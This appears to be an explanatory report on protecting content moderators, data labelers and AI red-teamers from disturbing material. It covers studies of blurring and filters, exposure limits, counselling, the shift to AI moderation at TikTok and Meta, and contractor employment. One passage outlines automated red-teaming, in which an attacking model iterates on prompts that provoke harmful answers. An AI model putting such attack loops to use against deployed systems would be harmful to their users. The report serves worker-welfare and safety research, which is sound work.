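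Reading may be easier than watching because the reader doesn't see or hear what happened, but a reader with a vivid imagination can still picture it. Gauthier and colleagues found that international moderators who often used mental imagery had somewhat worse PTSD symptoms. They did not test text separately, so this is only a hint that reading could cause similar problems.

Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output, are even harder to compare with moderators. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* pointed out the lack of direct evidence about them. Almost a year later, Gauthier and colleagues could still say only that similar risks might emerge if red-teamers had repeated exposure, pressure at work and too little support. There is no good estimate of how many red-teamers have PTSD or depression.

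Criterion A4 for PTSD concerns details of a traumatic event, but a model's story about torture may describe something that never happened, so it is unclear whether reading it would qualify, however upsetting it is. A red-teamer could become depressed, sleep badly or have intrusive thoughts without meeting the definition of PTSD, so a study that measured only PTSD could miss much of the harm.

A red-teamer also helps produce the material, for example by writing as a child abuser to see whether the model will assist. *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that this can cause harms specific to adversarial work, and compares red-teamers with moderators, actors, therapists and conflict photographers. An actor may find it hard to leave a role behind, and a red-teamer might have the same trouble after spending all day inventing a character's reasoning.

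Red-teamers who write their own prompts have more control than moderators. This could make the work easier for them, since research on other jobs links high demands combined with little control to depression. But they may also feel responsible for what they wrote. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by comparing these red-teamers with reviewers who only read the same conversations.

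## Which protections reduce the harm?

An employer can protect reviewers by keeping disturbing material from reaching them, making it less vivid, limiting the time they spend on it, and helping them cope with what they have seen. Safety engineers would try these roughly in that order, because keeping material from reviewers prevents the harm altogether, while counselling has to work separately for each person. Changes to how the material is displayed are the easiest to test, since an experimenter can blur an image and ask people how they feel a few minutes later, but such tests provide little evidence about who will be ill after a year in the job.

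### Keeping the material away

A platform can spare its moderators unnecessary repeat viewings by storing a digital fingerprint of each file they remove and automatically deleting matching copies. If people upload the same video of a killing 500 times, one moderator watches it instead of as many as 500. This works less well if uploaders edit the video enough to change its fingerprint. If a moderator removes the first copy by mistake, the platform will also delete the matching copies, so it needs a way to correct the error.

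Moderators can also stop watching once they have seen enough to decide. If the first ten seconds of a five-minute video are enough, stopping there spares the moderator about 97% of it. Sometimes moderators don't need to look at the picture at all. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) cites a press report that some Facebook moderators in 2019 could tell from the text alone that a post was unsuitable.

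Software can shorten the time moderators spend looking at each post by highlighting the offensive words or naming the rule the post may break. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which both kinds of help sped up moderation. Highlighting risks automation bias, since a moderator who reads only the highlighted words may miss a threat elsewhere in the post. Letting a model decide more cases by itself would further reduce moderators' exposure to harmful posts, but nobody would catch its errors in those cases.

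### Greyscale and blur

Removing colour is meant to make blood and wounds less striking while leaving their shapes visible. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested this on Google moderators during their ordinary work. The 76 moderators reviewed unmodified images for two weeks, then spent two weeks reviewing greyscale images that they could switch back to colour. They reported more positive feelings with greyscale, but no fewer negative ones, and still flagged the most violent images effectively.

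Another 37 moderators tried blurred images, which they could unblur by moving the mouse over them. Their positive feelings declined, and they found the blur irritating. These tests are unusually relevant because they involved real moderators and real queues. But no group kept the unmodified images for all four weeks, so a change in the material or the workload could have affected the results.

In later experiments with several hundred mock moderators, however, fixed blur and greyscale did not reduce anxiety, low mood or intrusive memories. Participants may have imagined whatever the blur or missing colour concealed. When they could choose how to view the images, they picked each of these options only about 15% of the time.

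Das and colleagues compared six versions of a moderation screen, using workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker sorted three sexual, three violent and three harmless images. Some workers saw a fixed blur, while others started with a strong blur that they could reduce.

| Screen design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Agreed that they "would feel emotionally drained from this work" |
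|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | about 12 points lower | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | about 27 points lower | 19% |
| A slider changes the blur | about 5 points lower | 36% |
| A click permanently clears a small area | about 2 points lower | 51% |
| The mouse temporarily clears the area beneath it | about the same | 18% |

The small accuracy differences for the three adjustable designs could be due to chance, and none of the designs significantly changed the time workers took. Clearing one area at a time with the mouse did best overall. It preserved accuracy, and workers who used it scored significantly lower on emotional exhaustion than those who saw unblurred images. Clicking to clear each area seems to have been tiresome enough to cancel any benefit.

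This is promising, but participants had seen only nine images when they answered the exhaustion questions, which asked them to imagine doing the work as a job. There was no significant difference in their current negative feelings. The Google moderators' blur was also easy to lift, yet it annoyed them, possibly because they had to lift it for image after image throughout a shift. Another possible reason is that moving the mouse brought back the original image, while Das and colleagues' design showed only a small part of it at a time.

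An employer should therefore let moderators choose these settings and turn them off. Facebook's controls in 2019 worked this way, and a psychologist on its staff argued that it would help moderators simply to have control over what they saw. But a moderator with a tight quota may not feel free to use a setting that slows her down.

### Drawings, cartoons and silent video

Software can also redraw an image in another style. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2023) tested this with violent or gruesome images on 107 people, mostly journalists and human rights investigators. A filter that turned a photograph into a black-and-white drawing reduced their average rating of negative feelings by 30%, from 2.16 to 1.50 on a scale that starts at 1. All but three people could still describe the picture. Blurring the whole image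 reduced negative feelings by 26%, but only seven people could tell what it showed.

Each of those percentages comes from a different image, so they don't rank the filters fairly. In a second test, participants saw all the filters applied to the same four images and rated the drawings least disturbing. But they said they would be most willing to use a filter that blurred only the disturbing part, even though they rated its images most disturbing. That filter left the rest of the photograph intact, which matters to an investigator trying to identify a street or a uniform.

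Participants saw both the original and filtered images, so they may have guessed which ones they were supposed to find easier. Describing a picture is also a lower standard than deciding whether it breaks a detailed rule. Many participants said they would often still need the original. They suggested looking at the filtered version first to prepare themselves, or using it when returning to an image they had already examined. The second use seems especially sensible, because an investigator may open the same file many times and need the full detail only once.

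In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 280 Mechanical Turk workers watch videos of car crashes. Negative feelings rose significantly among people who saw the clips in greyscale or with a blur, but not among those who saw cartoon versions or watched pleasant videos between the crashes. This doesn't prove that cartoons work better than greyscale, because two groups can have nearly equal rises with only one reaching statistical significance.

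People who tried these techniques in a smaller study said that cartoons could make them less accurate and that the pleasant videos slowed them down. Lee and colleagues also left out the most upsetting clips for ethical reasons, so the results may not apply to people who review footage such as beheadings.

Facebook's controls let moderators mute the sound as well. This spares them the screaming but may remove a spoken threat that would change the decision, so they need to be able to turn the sound back on. Showing still frames instead of the whole video removes sound and movement, but a short event can fall between frames. With one frame every ten seconds, a three-second assault has a 30% chance of appearing. Stills are therefore better for confirming that a video is violent than for clearing it as harmless.

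A reviewer who reads a written summary doesn't have to see the images, but she can't notice anything the summary omits. She could use the summary to decide whether and when to open the video.

### Making hateful text milder

Blurring a sentence makes it unreadable, so Park and colleagues changed the words instead. They asked 80 people, 11 of whom had moderation experience, to judge 100 Korean comments for a fictional news site. Half the comments were hateful. One set of participants read the originals, and another saw a grey bar over the name of the targeted group. A third read versions in which a language model had replaced the insults with milder wording. The last set saw both changes and could click to reveal the original words.

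| Version of the comments | Accuracy | Hateful comments removed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 62% | 18 minutes |
| Target hidden | 75% | 54% | 18 minutes |
| Insults reworded | 80% | 67% | 26 minutes |
| Both changes, with the option to reveal | 79% | 71% | 25 minutes |

The differences in accuracy and in the share of hateful comments removed could be due to chance. The rewording clearly slowed people down, though, and didn't measurably protect them. Mood worsened and fatigue increased in every group, with no significant difference between groups.

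Participants nevertheless rated the modified comments as less hateful, and 75% of those asked agreed that the rewording had protected them. An employer that judged the tool only by whether moderators said they liked it would probably call it a success.

Park and colleagues suggest that the extra time, and the effort of guessing what the writer originally said, may have cancelled the benefit of milder language. The sessions were also short and the groups had only 20 people each, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. A protection that makes each comment a little easier to read but adds 40% to the time it takes could leave a moderator worse off by the end of the day.

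Hiding words can also conceal what makes a comment offensive. Some participants kept comments that they later wanted to delete, often because the system had hidden a slur or replaced it with a neutral name for the group. People who could reveal the original words were able to catch these comments. Half of the interviewees from that group said they revealed the words often because they felt responsible for judging correctly. One limited himself to revealing the original insults twice, to protect himself.

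### Limiting the time

Employers can limit exposure per day, per stretch of work or by kind of material. In 2018, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said the company would limit its moderators to four hours of disturbing videos a day. Gauthier and colleagues also recommend daily limits, although their survey covered too narrow a range of hours to show whether such limits help.

A limit on exposure has to reduce the amount of material as well as the time. Suppose a moderator reviews 200 violent videos in six hours and her employer introduces a four-hour limit. If her quota stays at 200, she sees just as many videos but has 72 seconds for each instead of 108. She spends less time watching them, but she is under more pressure and will probably make more mistakes.

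Removing quotas on the worst material would address this directly. Das and colleagues cite press interviews in which moderators said quotas were stressful and constant accuracy checks were just as bad. Seeded cases, which some employers use to measure the catch rate, can add to this stress. Employers could lessen the pressure by using the results to adjust the team's workload instead of disciplining individuals, and by choosing mild material for the tests.

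Rotation moves people between disturbing material and safer work, such as spam. If harm rises in proportion to exposure, sharing eight hours of violent video among four people gives each of them a quarter of the harm but leaves the total unchanged. Rotation reduces the total only if harm rises faster at higher levels of exposure. Spence and DeMarco found clearly higher distress only among moderators who saw distressing material every day, which weakly suggests that entire days without it could help more than slightly shorter daily sessions. A drawback of rotation is that people who return to a queue after a week away may have forgotten some of its rules.

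A break needs to provide real relief from the task. Lee and colleagues' experiment with pleasant videos had encouraging results, but Park and colleagues cite an experiment by Cook and colleagues in which cute or relaxing images during breaks did not help people who moderated abusive text. Employers shouldn't assume that a short break with pleasant images makes up for long exposure to abuse.

Freedom to skip cases lets a moderator avoid the material that affects her most. One of Park and colleagues' participants said comments attacking her own gender would hurt more if she could see the target, and a new parent might feel the same about videos of injured children. Somebody else still has to review the skipped case, so skipping reduces harm most when a colleague finds the case easier. Moderators also need to be able to skip without penalty. If skipped cases lower a moderator's productivity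 score, she will probably skip only when she is already very upset.

### Helping people cope

Counselling can help a moderator recognise symptoms early and get treatment before she has to leave the job. She is more likely to be honest if the counsellor doesn't report to her manager, since she could otherwise lose a shift or a contract for admitting to nightmares. Counselling should therefore be independent, meaning that the employer pays for it but learns nothing about individuals. Moderators should also be able to attend during paid hours.

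Malgwi, the psychologist and former Facebook moderator, proposes something similar for data workers in *A Mental Health Intervention for Data Workers* (2025). According to She Writes AI Community's *Mental Health Support for Data Laborers*, she developed a pilot that would offer them several forms of professional therapy, with support from the Distributed AI Research Institute, an independent research group. She also founded a non-profit in Africa to provide mental health support to these workers. Many of them earn less than two dollars an hour, so advising them to find their own therapist would not help. The proposal draws on experience of the job, but a trial would be needed to show how much the therapy helps.

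Cognitive restructuring means examining automatic negative thoughts. A moderator who thinks "I am a failure" because she missed a violent video would write the thought down, look for evidence for and against it, and try to reach a fairer conclusion, such as "I missed one video out of 300". Gauthier and colleagues recommend training in this technique because such thoughts were closely linked to worse symptoms in their surveys. Therapists use it successfully for depression and PTSD in other groups, but most of those patients aren't exposed to new traumatic material the next day.

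The same difference matters for visual tasks, in which a person briefly recalls a disturbing scene and then plays a game such as *Tetris*, mentally rotating the pieces. The game is meant to compete with the scene for the mind's limited capacity for images, so that the memory becomes less vivid and intrudes less often. Trials with accident patients and hospital staff have found fewer intrusive memories afterwards. But a patient may have one crash to deal with, while a moderator could see several new disturbing scenes every shift. She would need to know which of them to target and have paid time to do it.

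Peer support gives moderators someone to talk to who already understands the work. This may matter most to those who tell few people about their job, a habit that Gauthier and colleagues linked to worse symptoms. Peers can discuss how they are sleeping or coping without describing the videos, so they don't expose each other to more of the material. Employers also shouldn't make everyone recount a bad case straight after it happens, because research on trauma survivors has found that a single debriefing session like this doesn't prevent PTSD and might make some people worse.

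Red-teamers need help with the roles they play as well as the material they see. *When Testing AI Tests Us* proposes borrowing protections from professions with similar demands, such as acting and therapy. Actors, for example, use de-roling, a deliberate routine for leaving a character behind, such as taking off a costume or saying their own name. A red-teamer who has spent the afternoon writing as a child abuser could close the account she used for the role, record what she found in her own words and talk to a colleague before going home. This takes little time and could plausibly help, but a routine that works after a play might not be enough after eight hours of simulated abuse.

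### Do wellness programmes shift responsibility onto workers?

Critics argue that resilience training and meditation teach workers to tolerate a hazard that the employer should reduce. A moderator who becomes ill may then seem to have failed to cope. The objection is strongest when a company offers wellness sessions but leaves the quota unchanged, so moderators have to catch up on the videos they missed.

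Defenders of wellbeing support can cite a study, described by Zevo Health, in which moderators valued training, group sessions and individual support, and many wanted more. Zevo sells wellbeing services to employers, so it has an interest in that finding, but there is no reason to doubt that many of the moderators meant what they said. Even with sensible limits on exposure, someone will occasionally see something terrible and need help.

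Gauthier and colleagues argue that working conditions, such as quotas and lack of support, are probably the most important to change. But their evidence doesn't fully separate working conditions from wellness programmes, because they measured workplace culture with statements such as "Wellness is part of my company's culture" and "I have access to mental health resources at work". A good score could therefore partly reflect the wellness programmes that critics distrust.

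The critics are right that an employer should first remove needless viewings and lower the quota, then offer help with the exposure that remains. The employer can check whether its programme is shifting the burden onto moderators by asking whether those who attend a session have fewer cases to finish that day.

Cheerful messages are a poor substitute for either. Lee and colleagues showed one group messages saying they were "making the world a safer place", but the group's negative feelings still rose significantly. People in the smaller study who tried such messages described them as motivating, but also annoying and repetitive.

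### Does screening protect applicants or discriminate?

Screening before hiring is meant to keep people out of a job that is likely to make them ill. The stable averages among TaskUs's screened moderators can't show whether screening works, because the study had no comparison group.

Even a reasonably good test would unfairly turn away many people who could do the job safely. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants would become ill, and a questionnaire identifies 70% of them but wrongly flags 30% of the others. The company would reject 38 people, of whom 14 would have become ill and 24 would not. Of the 62 it accepted, six would become ill, so the illness rate among new moderators would fall from 20% to about 10%.

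Rejecting applicants by broad category is harder to defend than using a test of this kind. Das and colleagues discuss a theory that people under 25 are at greater risk because the brain regions that regulate emotion are still maturing. Their experiment found no sign that younger workers were more sensitive, but it included too few of them to settle the question. Refusing everyone under 25, or everyone who has ever been depressed, would exclude many healthy people because of a difference between group averages. It would also encourage applicants to hide a history of depression and, once hired, to avoid the counsellor.

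Informed consent leaves more of the decision to the applicant. Moderators in the study described by Zevo Health said detailed examples during recruitment had prepared them for the job. The employer should describe the worst material as well as the typical. It should also ask for consent again before moving anyone to a different queue, which Raina Singh's employer failed to do. Consent means less when an applicant has no other way to pay the rent, so it can't excuse an employer from reducing workers' exposure.

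A company could reasonably use a validated test to advise applicants privately and to offer those at high risk a different job at the same pay. Rejecting applicants outright requires much better evidence that the test predicts illness in this work.

### Research teams that handle harmful text

Researchers who build collections of hateful or violent text often expose themselves and the people who label it to distressing material. Even ordinary material can be distressing in bulk. Das and colleagues cite a 2000 report by the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language data for research. In that report, people who labeled news articles had nightmares and felt overwhelmed by bad news.

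A team can often reduce how much people will have to read before it hires anyone. Having five people label each of 10,000 comments takes 50,000 readings. If two people label each comment and a third reads only the 20% on which they disagree, the total is 22,000. The team loses some information about how widely opinions differ, so this works better for a project that needs one reliable label per comment than for a study of disagreement.

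Park and colleagues warned participants about the hate speech beforehand and let them withdraw at any time. Das and colleagues recruited only workers who had a qualification for adult content and showed each of them just nine images. These precautions are sensible for a short experiment, but a doctoral student may spend a year choosing examples, checking labels and investigating a classifier's mistakes. A supervisor should count those hours too, share the reading among the team and agree in advance that anyone can stop without losing credit for the work. Hiding the text by default in spreadsheets and slides also helps, because people then see it only when they need to.

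### The protections compared

| Protection | Strength of the evidence | Basis | Cost in accuracy or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal of known copies | Strong for the files it matches | Nobody has to view the copy | Repeats any mistake made about the first copy |
| Blur that clears only under the mouse | Promising in the short term | Das and colleagues' crowd workers expected less exhaustion | None found |
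| Drawing-style filter | Promising in the short term | Sarridis and colleagues' participants had fewer negative feelings | Loses fine detail |
| Greyscale that can be turned off | Mixed | Positive feelings rose at Google, but mock moderators did not benefit | Loses colour cues |
| Cartoon filter or pleasant videos between clips | Tentative | Lee and colleagues found no significant rise in negative feelings | Less accuracy or slower work, according to users |
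| Therapy, cognitive techniques and visual tasks | Good in some other groups, uncertain for moderators | Trials with patients and other workers | Paid time away from review |
| Daily limits and rotation | Weak and mixed | Surveys of moderators with different exposure | Fewer cases per person |
| Screening with resilience training | Weak | TaskUs moderators stayed stable, without a comparison group | Excludes people who would have coped |
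| Detailed warning before hiring | Weak | Moderators' own accounts | Little |
| Milder wording of hateful text | No measured benefit | Park and colleagues' experiment | About 40% slower |
| Fixed blur | Poor | No benefit to mock moderators | Accuracy 12 to 27 points lower in Das and colleagues' test |

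## Can AI take over the harmful material?

AI can take over part of the harmful material. Software already removes most of the videos that TikTok takes down. But every method of automation still requires people to look at some harmful material, and it is unclear whether the remaining moderators see less of the worst of it.

### Known files, new files and written rules

The digital fingerprints that spare moderators from seeing the same material again are short codes. To make one, the software might shrink an image to a small grey grid and record whether each square is brighter than the next. A resized copy gives nearly the same code, so the software compares images by counting how many digits of their codes differ. If the codes have 64 digits and the limit is eight, two images whose codes differ in three digits match. A looser limit catches more edited copies but also more unrelated images.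 Companies can share the codes without sharing the images, so one person's viewing of an image can spare moderators at other companies from seeing it. TikTok also compares sound with earlier violations, according to Social Media Today's *TikTok publishes first transparency report on EU hate speech removal*.

A person still has to confirm the first copy, and the matching then has to catch the others. In the summer of 2026, a blogger's livestream of his self-harm stayed on TikTok for about 15 minutes. TikTok said its AI had flagged the video within minutes, but the moderator who tried to remove it got an error message. Three weeks later, hundreds of versions were still circulating, according to LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation's mental health'*. Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, reported one of them and was told that it broke no rules.

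Classifiers learn from examples that people have labeled, so they can score each new upload, including files that nobody has seen before. TikTok's systems examine images, sound, keywords, links and even body posture, so they can consider a cigarette together with the position of a hand, according to The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026). TikTok says the systems remove a video automatically only when they are highly confident. A video goes to a person if it shows a bottle that might be kombucha or beer, or a religious symbol that resembles an extremist logo.

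A language model can apply a written policy directly. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a prompt that combines an instruction, the policy and the content, which can include the account's name, follower count and recent posts. The model reasons about the case, then gives a verdict with a probability. If a platform changes a rule, it can edit the policy instead of having people relabel thousands of examples. People still have to write the policy, test the model on cases that experts have judged, and notice when users invent a new code word. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that AI "can only look backward", while moderation depends on context, time and intention.

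### Harmful answers from AI models

AI feedback reduces how much harmful material people see when developers train a chatbot. Instead of a worker, another model compares two answers and chooses the one that better follows written principles, such as giving less help to someone planning violence. In Anthropic's 2022 version, AI ratings replaced human ratings of harmfulness, but people still rated helpfulness. People also have to write the principles and check a sample of the AI ratings, because the chatbot will learn any consistent mistake in those ratings.

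*Who Sees the Dark for AI?*, an essay on data work, argues that a chatbot's refusals still depend on people who gathered, labeled and ranked disturbing examples. On this view, exposure to the material moves out of sight rather than disappearing. The essay has no figures on how much has moved, but it suggests that developers could show this by stating, in their published dataset and model documentation, who reviewed the dangerous material, for how long, and whether they could refuse.

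In automated red-teaming, one model writes prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer, the model under test replies, and a third model scores the reply. The attacking model then writes variations on the prompts that worked. People choose which harms to look for, check that the scores are right and think of attacks the software hasn't tried.

Using software to write the prompts removes much of the role-play from a red-teamer's job but may increase the amount of harmful text she reads. Suppose she used to write 100 prompts a day, ten of which produced something harmful. The software now tries 10,000 a day and gets 1,000 harmful replies. If she checks 100 of those, she reads ten times as many harmful replies as before. She would be better off checking only a few from each group of similar replies.

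### What the companies' figures show

TikTok's quarterly reports give the clearest public record of the shift to automation. The table uses the company's own worldwide figures, as reported by Tech-ish (*TikTok pulled over half a million videos in Kenya last quarter*, 2025), News Trends (2026), The Korea Times and Elton (*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026). The last column is calculated from the others.

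| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed automatically | Other removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 189 million | 87% | 25 million |
| July–September 2025 | 205 million | 91% | 18 million |
| January–March 2026 | 184 million | 97% | 6 million |
| April–June 2026 | 188 million | over 97% | under 6 million |

Removals that weren't automatic fell by about three-quarters in less than a year. TikTok's US business now publishes its own figures (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data*), so the later totals may not cover the same countries. But the worldwide total hardly changed, so a difference in coverage is unlikely to explain most of the fall.

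Moderators' exposure may not have fallen by three quarters, because the figures leave out videos that a moderator watched and decided to keep, and they don't measure how long anyone spent watching. They also leave out appeals. TikTok restored 8.8 million of the videos it removed in the first quarter of 2026, which is more than the six million removals that weren't automatic. If people reviewed most of those appeals, they may have watched more videos to correct removals than to make them.

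The share of removals made automatically also depends on what a company counts. TikTok reported removing 27.8 million pieces of content in the EU in the first half of 2025 and about 112 million in the second half, when it included comments for the first time. Global Dating Insights reports that software handled 93.8% of the second-half removals without human review. Using software to delete millions of rude comments raises that percentage but doesn't reduce the number of violent videos moderators have to watch.

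Published viewing hours would be much more useful. The website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, carries a claim that automation has cut the remaining moderators' exposure to graphic material by up to 60%, but the claim cites only unnamed reports and deserves no weight. Meanwhile, Meta moved its enforcement reports from quarterly to twice a year in 2026, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

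### How often are the machines right?

TikTok claimed in its *Digital Services Act* (2025) that its moderation in the EU was 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025. Its worldwide figures for early 2026 look worse, since it reversed about 5% of its removals. At least 2.8 million of the restored videos must have been removed automatically, because only six million videos were removed any other way. The two figures cover different periods and regions, so they don't contradict each other, but mistaken removals that users never appealed would add to the 5%.

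Meta makes stronger claims. Meta (2026) announced that in early tests, its newer AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that by November, the company said the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. If the tests are comparable, the reduction in mistakes is much smaller in other categories, and in some the AI could be worse than people.

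An average can also hide differences between languages. Meta says its systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but its announcement gives no error rates for any of them. Employees told The Guardian that the systems often misunderstand nuance, especially outside English. TikTok's systems may have a similar limit in Korean. They made about 87% of removals in South Korea, compared with 97% worldwide, which left about four times as large a share to other methods. Korean users may instead post more material that depends on context, but either way, automation has relieved Korean-speaking moderators less than the global figure suggests.

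There is less independent evidence, and it goes out of date quickly. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) tested language models on ten collections of human-labeled text, covering hate speech, sexism, stereotypes and emotional toxicity. It found weaknesses in the models and recommended adding human oversight, though newer models may do better. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, an October 2026 comment to the board that reviews Meta's decisions, listed interpreting context as a persistent problem.

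Ouazar helped with a more direct comparison at TikTok. Human teams and the AI judged the same footage, and the company compared the results every week. She told LBC that the AI was improving "but very slowly", and that her team kept answering that it wasn't ready. She lost her job in the cuts that followed, which may bias her account, and her experience ended in 2025. Agreement with moderators is also an imperfect test, because a model that copied all their mistakes would agree with them perfectly.

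### Does the remaining queue get worse?

Some critics fear that automation leaves people with a smaller queue made up of the worst and most ambiguous items. Suppose moderators review 10,000 items, of which 1,000 are severe. If software removes 8,000 items, 7,900 of them mild, the remaining 2,000 include 900 severe ones, so the severe share rises from 10% to 45%.

The total number of severe items has still fallen by a tenth, but whether each moderator sees fewer of them depends on how many moderators remain.

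| Moderators | Items each | Severe items each |
|---|---|---|
| 10, before automation | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10, after automation | 200 | 90 |
| 9, after automation | 222 | 100 |
| 5, after automation | 400 | 180 |
| 2, after automation | 1,000 | 450 |

If the company cuts staff in proportion to the number of items, the two remaining moderators are as busy as before, but each sees four and a half times as many severe items. With fewer than nine moderators, each sees more severe material than before automation. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that, according to Meta employees, layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. In this example, halving the team would raise the number of severe items each moderator sees from 100 to 180.

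But this result assumes that software removes mostly mild items. If 900 of the 8,000 items it removed were severe, only 100 of the remaining 2,000 would be, or 5%, and even a team of two moderators would see 50 each. Severe items can be easy to judge. A known video of child abuse is among the most severe material and the easiest to classify, while a sarcastic insult may be mild but very hard to classify.

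Company statements suggest that AI will take over some of the harmful material but not all of it. TikTok says it sends people ambiguous cases such as misinformation and bullying, so their queue may have become harder to judge but less graphic. Meta says AI will take on "repetitive reviews of graphic content", which would help moderators a great deal. But it also says people will keep making the highest-risk decisions, such as reports to the police, some of which will involve terrible material.

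Some evidence supports the critics' concern. In 2023, Facebook was telling some users that it had too many reports to review theirs, and Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that Facebook's tools had rated these reports as lower risk. Removing milder reports from the human queue makes severe ones a larger share of what remains. Ouazar lists terrorism, rape, child sexual exploitation and self-harm among the material TikTok's moderators saw. Severe material was therefore reaching people when automation already made most removals, but the list doesn't show whether its share was growing.

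None of this confirms or refutes the pattern. To test it, a platform would have to publish how many severe items each reviewer sees per shift, before and after automation. A British parliamentary committee complained that TikTok had presented no credible data showing that its changes would improve moderation, according to Nation.Cymru. TikTok disputed this.

Some items will be both severe and ambiguous, such as footage of a killing that could be propaganda or evidence of a war crime. Gauthier and colleagues note that moderation still needs people because of ambiguity and cultural differences, although human moderation is often regarded as a temporary fix until automation is finished. A moderator has to watch such footage closely, perhaps several times, so counting the items she reviews would understate her exposure.

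### Wrong removals and repeated mistakes

Automation can harm users by removing posts that broke no rules. TikTok penalised a video that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact had made to expose misinformation about a conflict in the Middle East. The charity appealed, and TikTok upheld the decision without a meaningful explanation. Full Fact then asked in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* whether a human had ever looked at the video. After the article appeared, TikTok restored the video and blamed a moderation error, but most users can't publish an article that a company will notice.

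A Meta employee said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case. The company replied that users can appeal. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. More people may have reported takedowns to the group, and Meta announced its newer systems only in March, so AI can't have caused the whole increase. In *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian account of the same employees' concerns, one employee points out that software works much faster than people, so its mistakes can spread much further.

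Models can also learn the mistakes of human reviewers. Meta trains its moderation models on reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. If hurried reviewers often mistook a dialect's ordinary slang for abuse, the model will probably do the same. Testing it against more of those reviewers' decisions would count its mistakes as correct. To find them, a platform needs fresh judgements from people who know the dialect and have time to think.

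A company that changes moderation models has to test the new one, which means more labeling and possibly more exposure to harmful material. Meta, for example, recently told staff to replace Google's Gemini with its own Muse Spark for moderation. A company can reuse old test cases, but new slang and new kinds of abuse need new labels. TikTok described Ouazar's work on its AI as a way to shield moderators from the most harmful content, yet human teams had to moderate the same footage to provide the comparison. Quinn's *Campaigners Demand TikTok "Comes Clean" Over AI Job Cuts* reports that about a third of the London jobs TikTok put at risk in 2025 were in a team that did work such as data labeling. Those cuts also took away moderators' income, and reducing exposure doesn't make up for that by itself.

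### The case for moving faster

Supporters of faster automation think any avoidable exposure is wrong. If software can decide a case as well as a person, nothing justifies the harm of making someone watch a murder. Preserving jobs doesn't justify it either, they argue, since nobody would have workers strip asbestos by hand to keep them employed. A platform can also undo a mistaken removal, but not a moderator's memory of what she watched. In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, Heer (2026) quotes the writer Charles Arthur, who observes that people disapprove when moderation traumatises humans, then complain about jobs and accountability when AI does it instead.

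Not all moderators want AI to take over their work. In Gazeta's *A rotina traumatizante dos moderadores de redes sociais*, a BBC reporter describes interviewing former moderators, mostly in East Africa, who all called the work traumatic. The reporter expected them to support full automation, but they spoke of their immense pride in the work. Their pride deserves respect, but it doesn't justify having moderators view harmful material unnecessarily.

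The argument for speed is convincing for known copies and for graphic material that software can identify reliably. It is much weaker where software misses more than people do, because users see what it misses. If a moderator would have removed a video on first viewing, but software leaves it up until 100 people have watched it, automation has spared one paid adult and exposed 100 users, some of whom may be children. York and McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accept in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) that platforms will keep using these systems. The group has argued since 2020 that the systems should be highly transparent. Published miss rates would show when a platform is protecting its moderators by exposing its users to more harmful material.

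## What terms do these workers have, and what can they enforce?

Most people who moderate content or label data work for a contractor or take paid tasks from a website. Few work directly for the company whose platform or AI model they help make safe. If the work makes a moderator ill or her pay doesn't arrive, she may struggle to find out which company is responsible.

### Who employs them?

In an example from BehanBox, an Indian news site, a woman in an outsourcing centre in Chittoor, a city in southern India, might label data for a company in London while a start-up in Hyderabad employs her. The London client typically chooses the material, the deadline and the required accuracy. The start-up pays her and has most of an employer's legal duties. If she asks the start-up for a lower quota, it may answer that the client set it, and the client can answer a request for a counsellor by saying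 that she isn't its employee.

According to BehanBox, clients push down the price of these contracts and contractors compete on labour costs. Suppose two firms bid for a moderation contract. Each needs $5 an hour for wages, offices and managers, and one adds 50 cents for counselling. The client sees that one bid is 10% higher but may not know why. The client could require counselling and a maximum caseload in the contract, so that no bidder could save money by leaving them out.

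In the African consultations for Aapti Institute's report, participants said that several layers of subcontracting left workers unsure who was responsible for their wages, complaints or mental health care. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* argues that companies use this arrangement to place responsibility on contractors in countries with weak enforcement of labour laws.

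Websites such as Outlier and Mechanical Turk usually class their workers as independent contractors, so these workers have no employer. Some live in richer countries. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, from Brighton in England, who noticed an advertisement for Outlier in December 2024, when he was about to start a PhD in literature. According to Aapti Institute, Uber began a trial in September 2025 that let its drivers in 12 Indian cities label data through the company.

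### Pay, targets and job security

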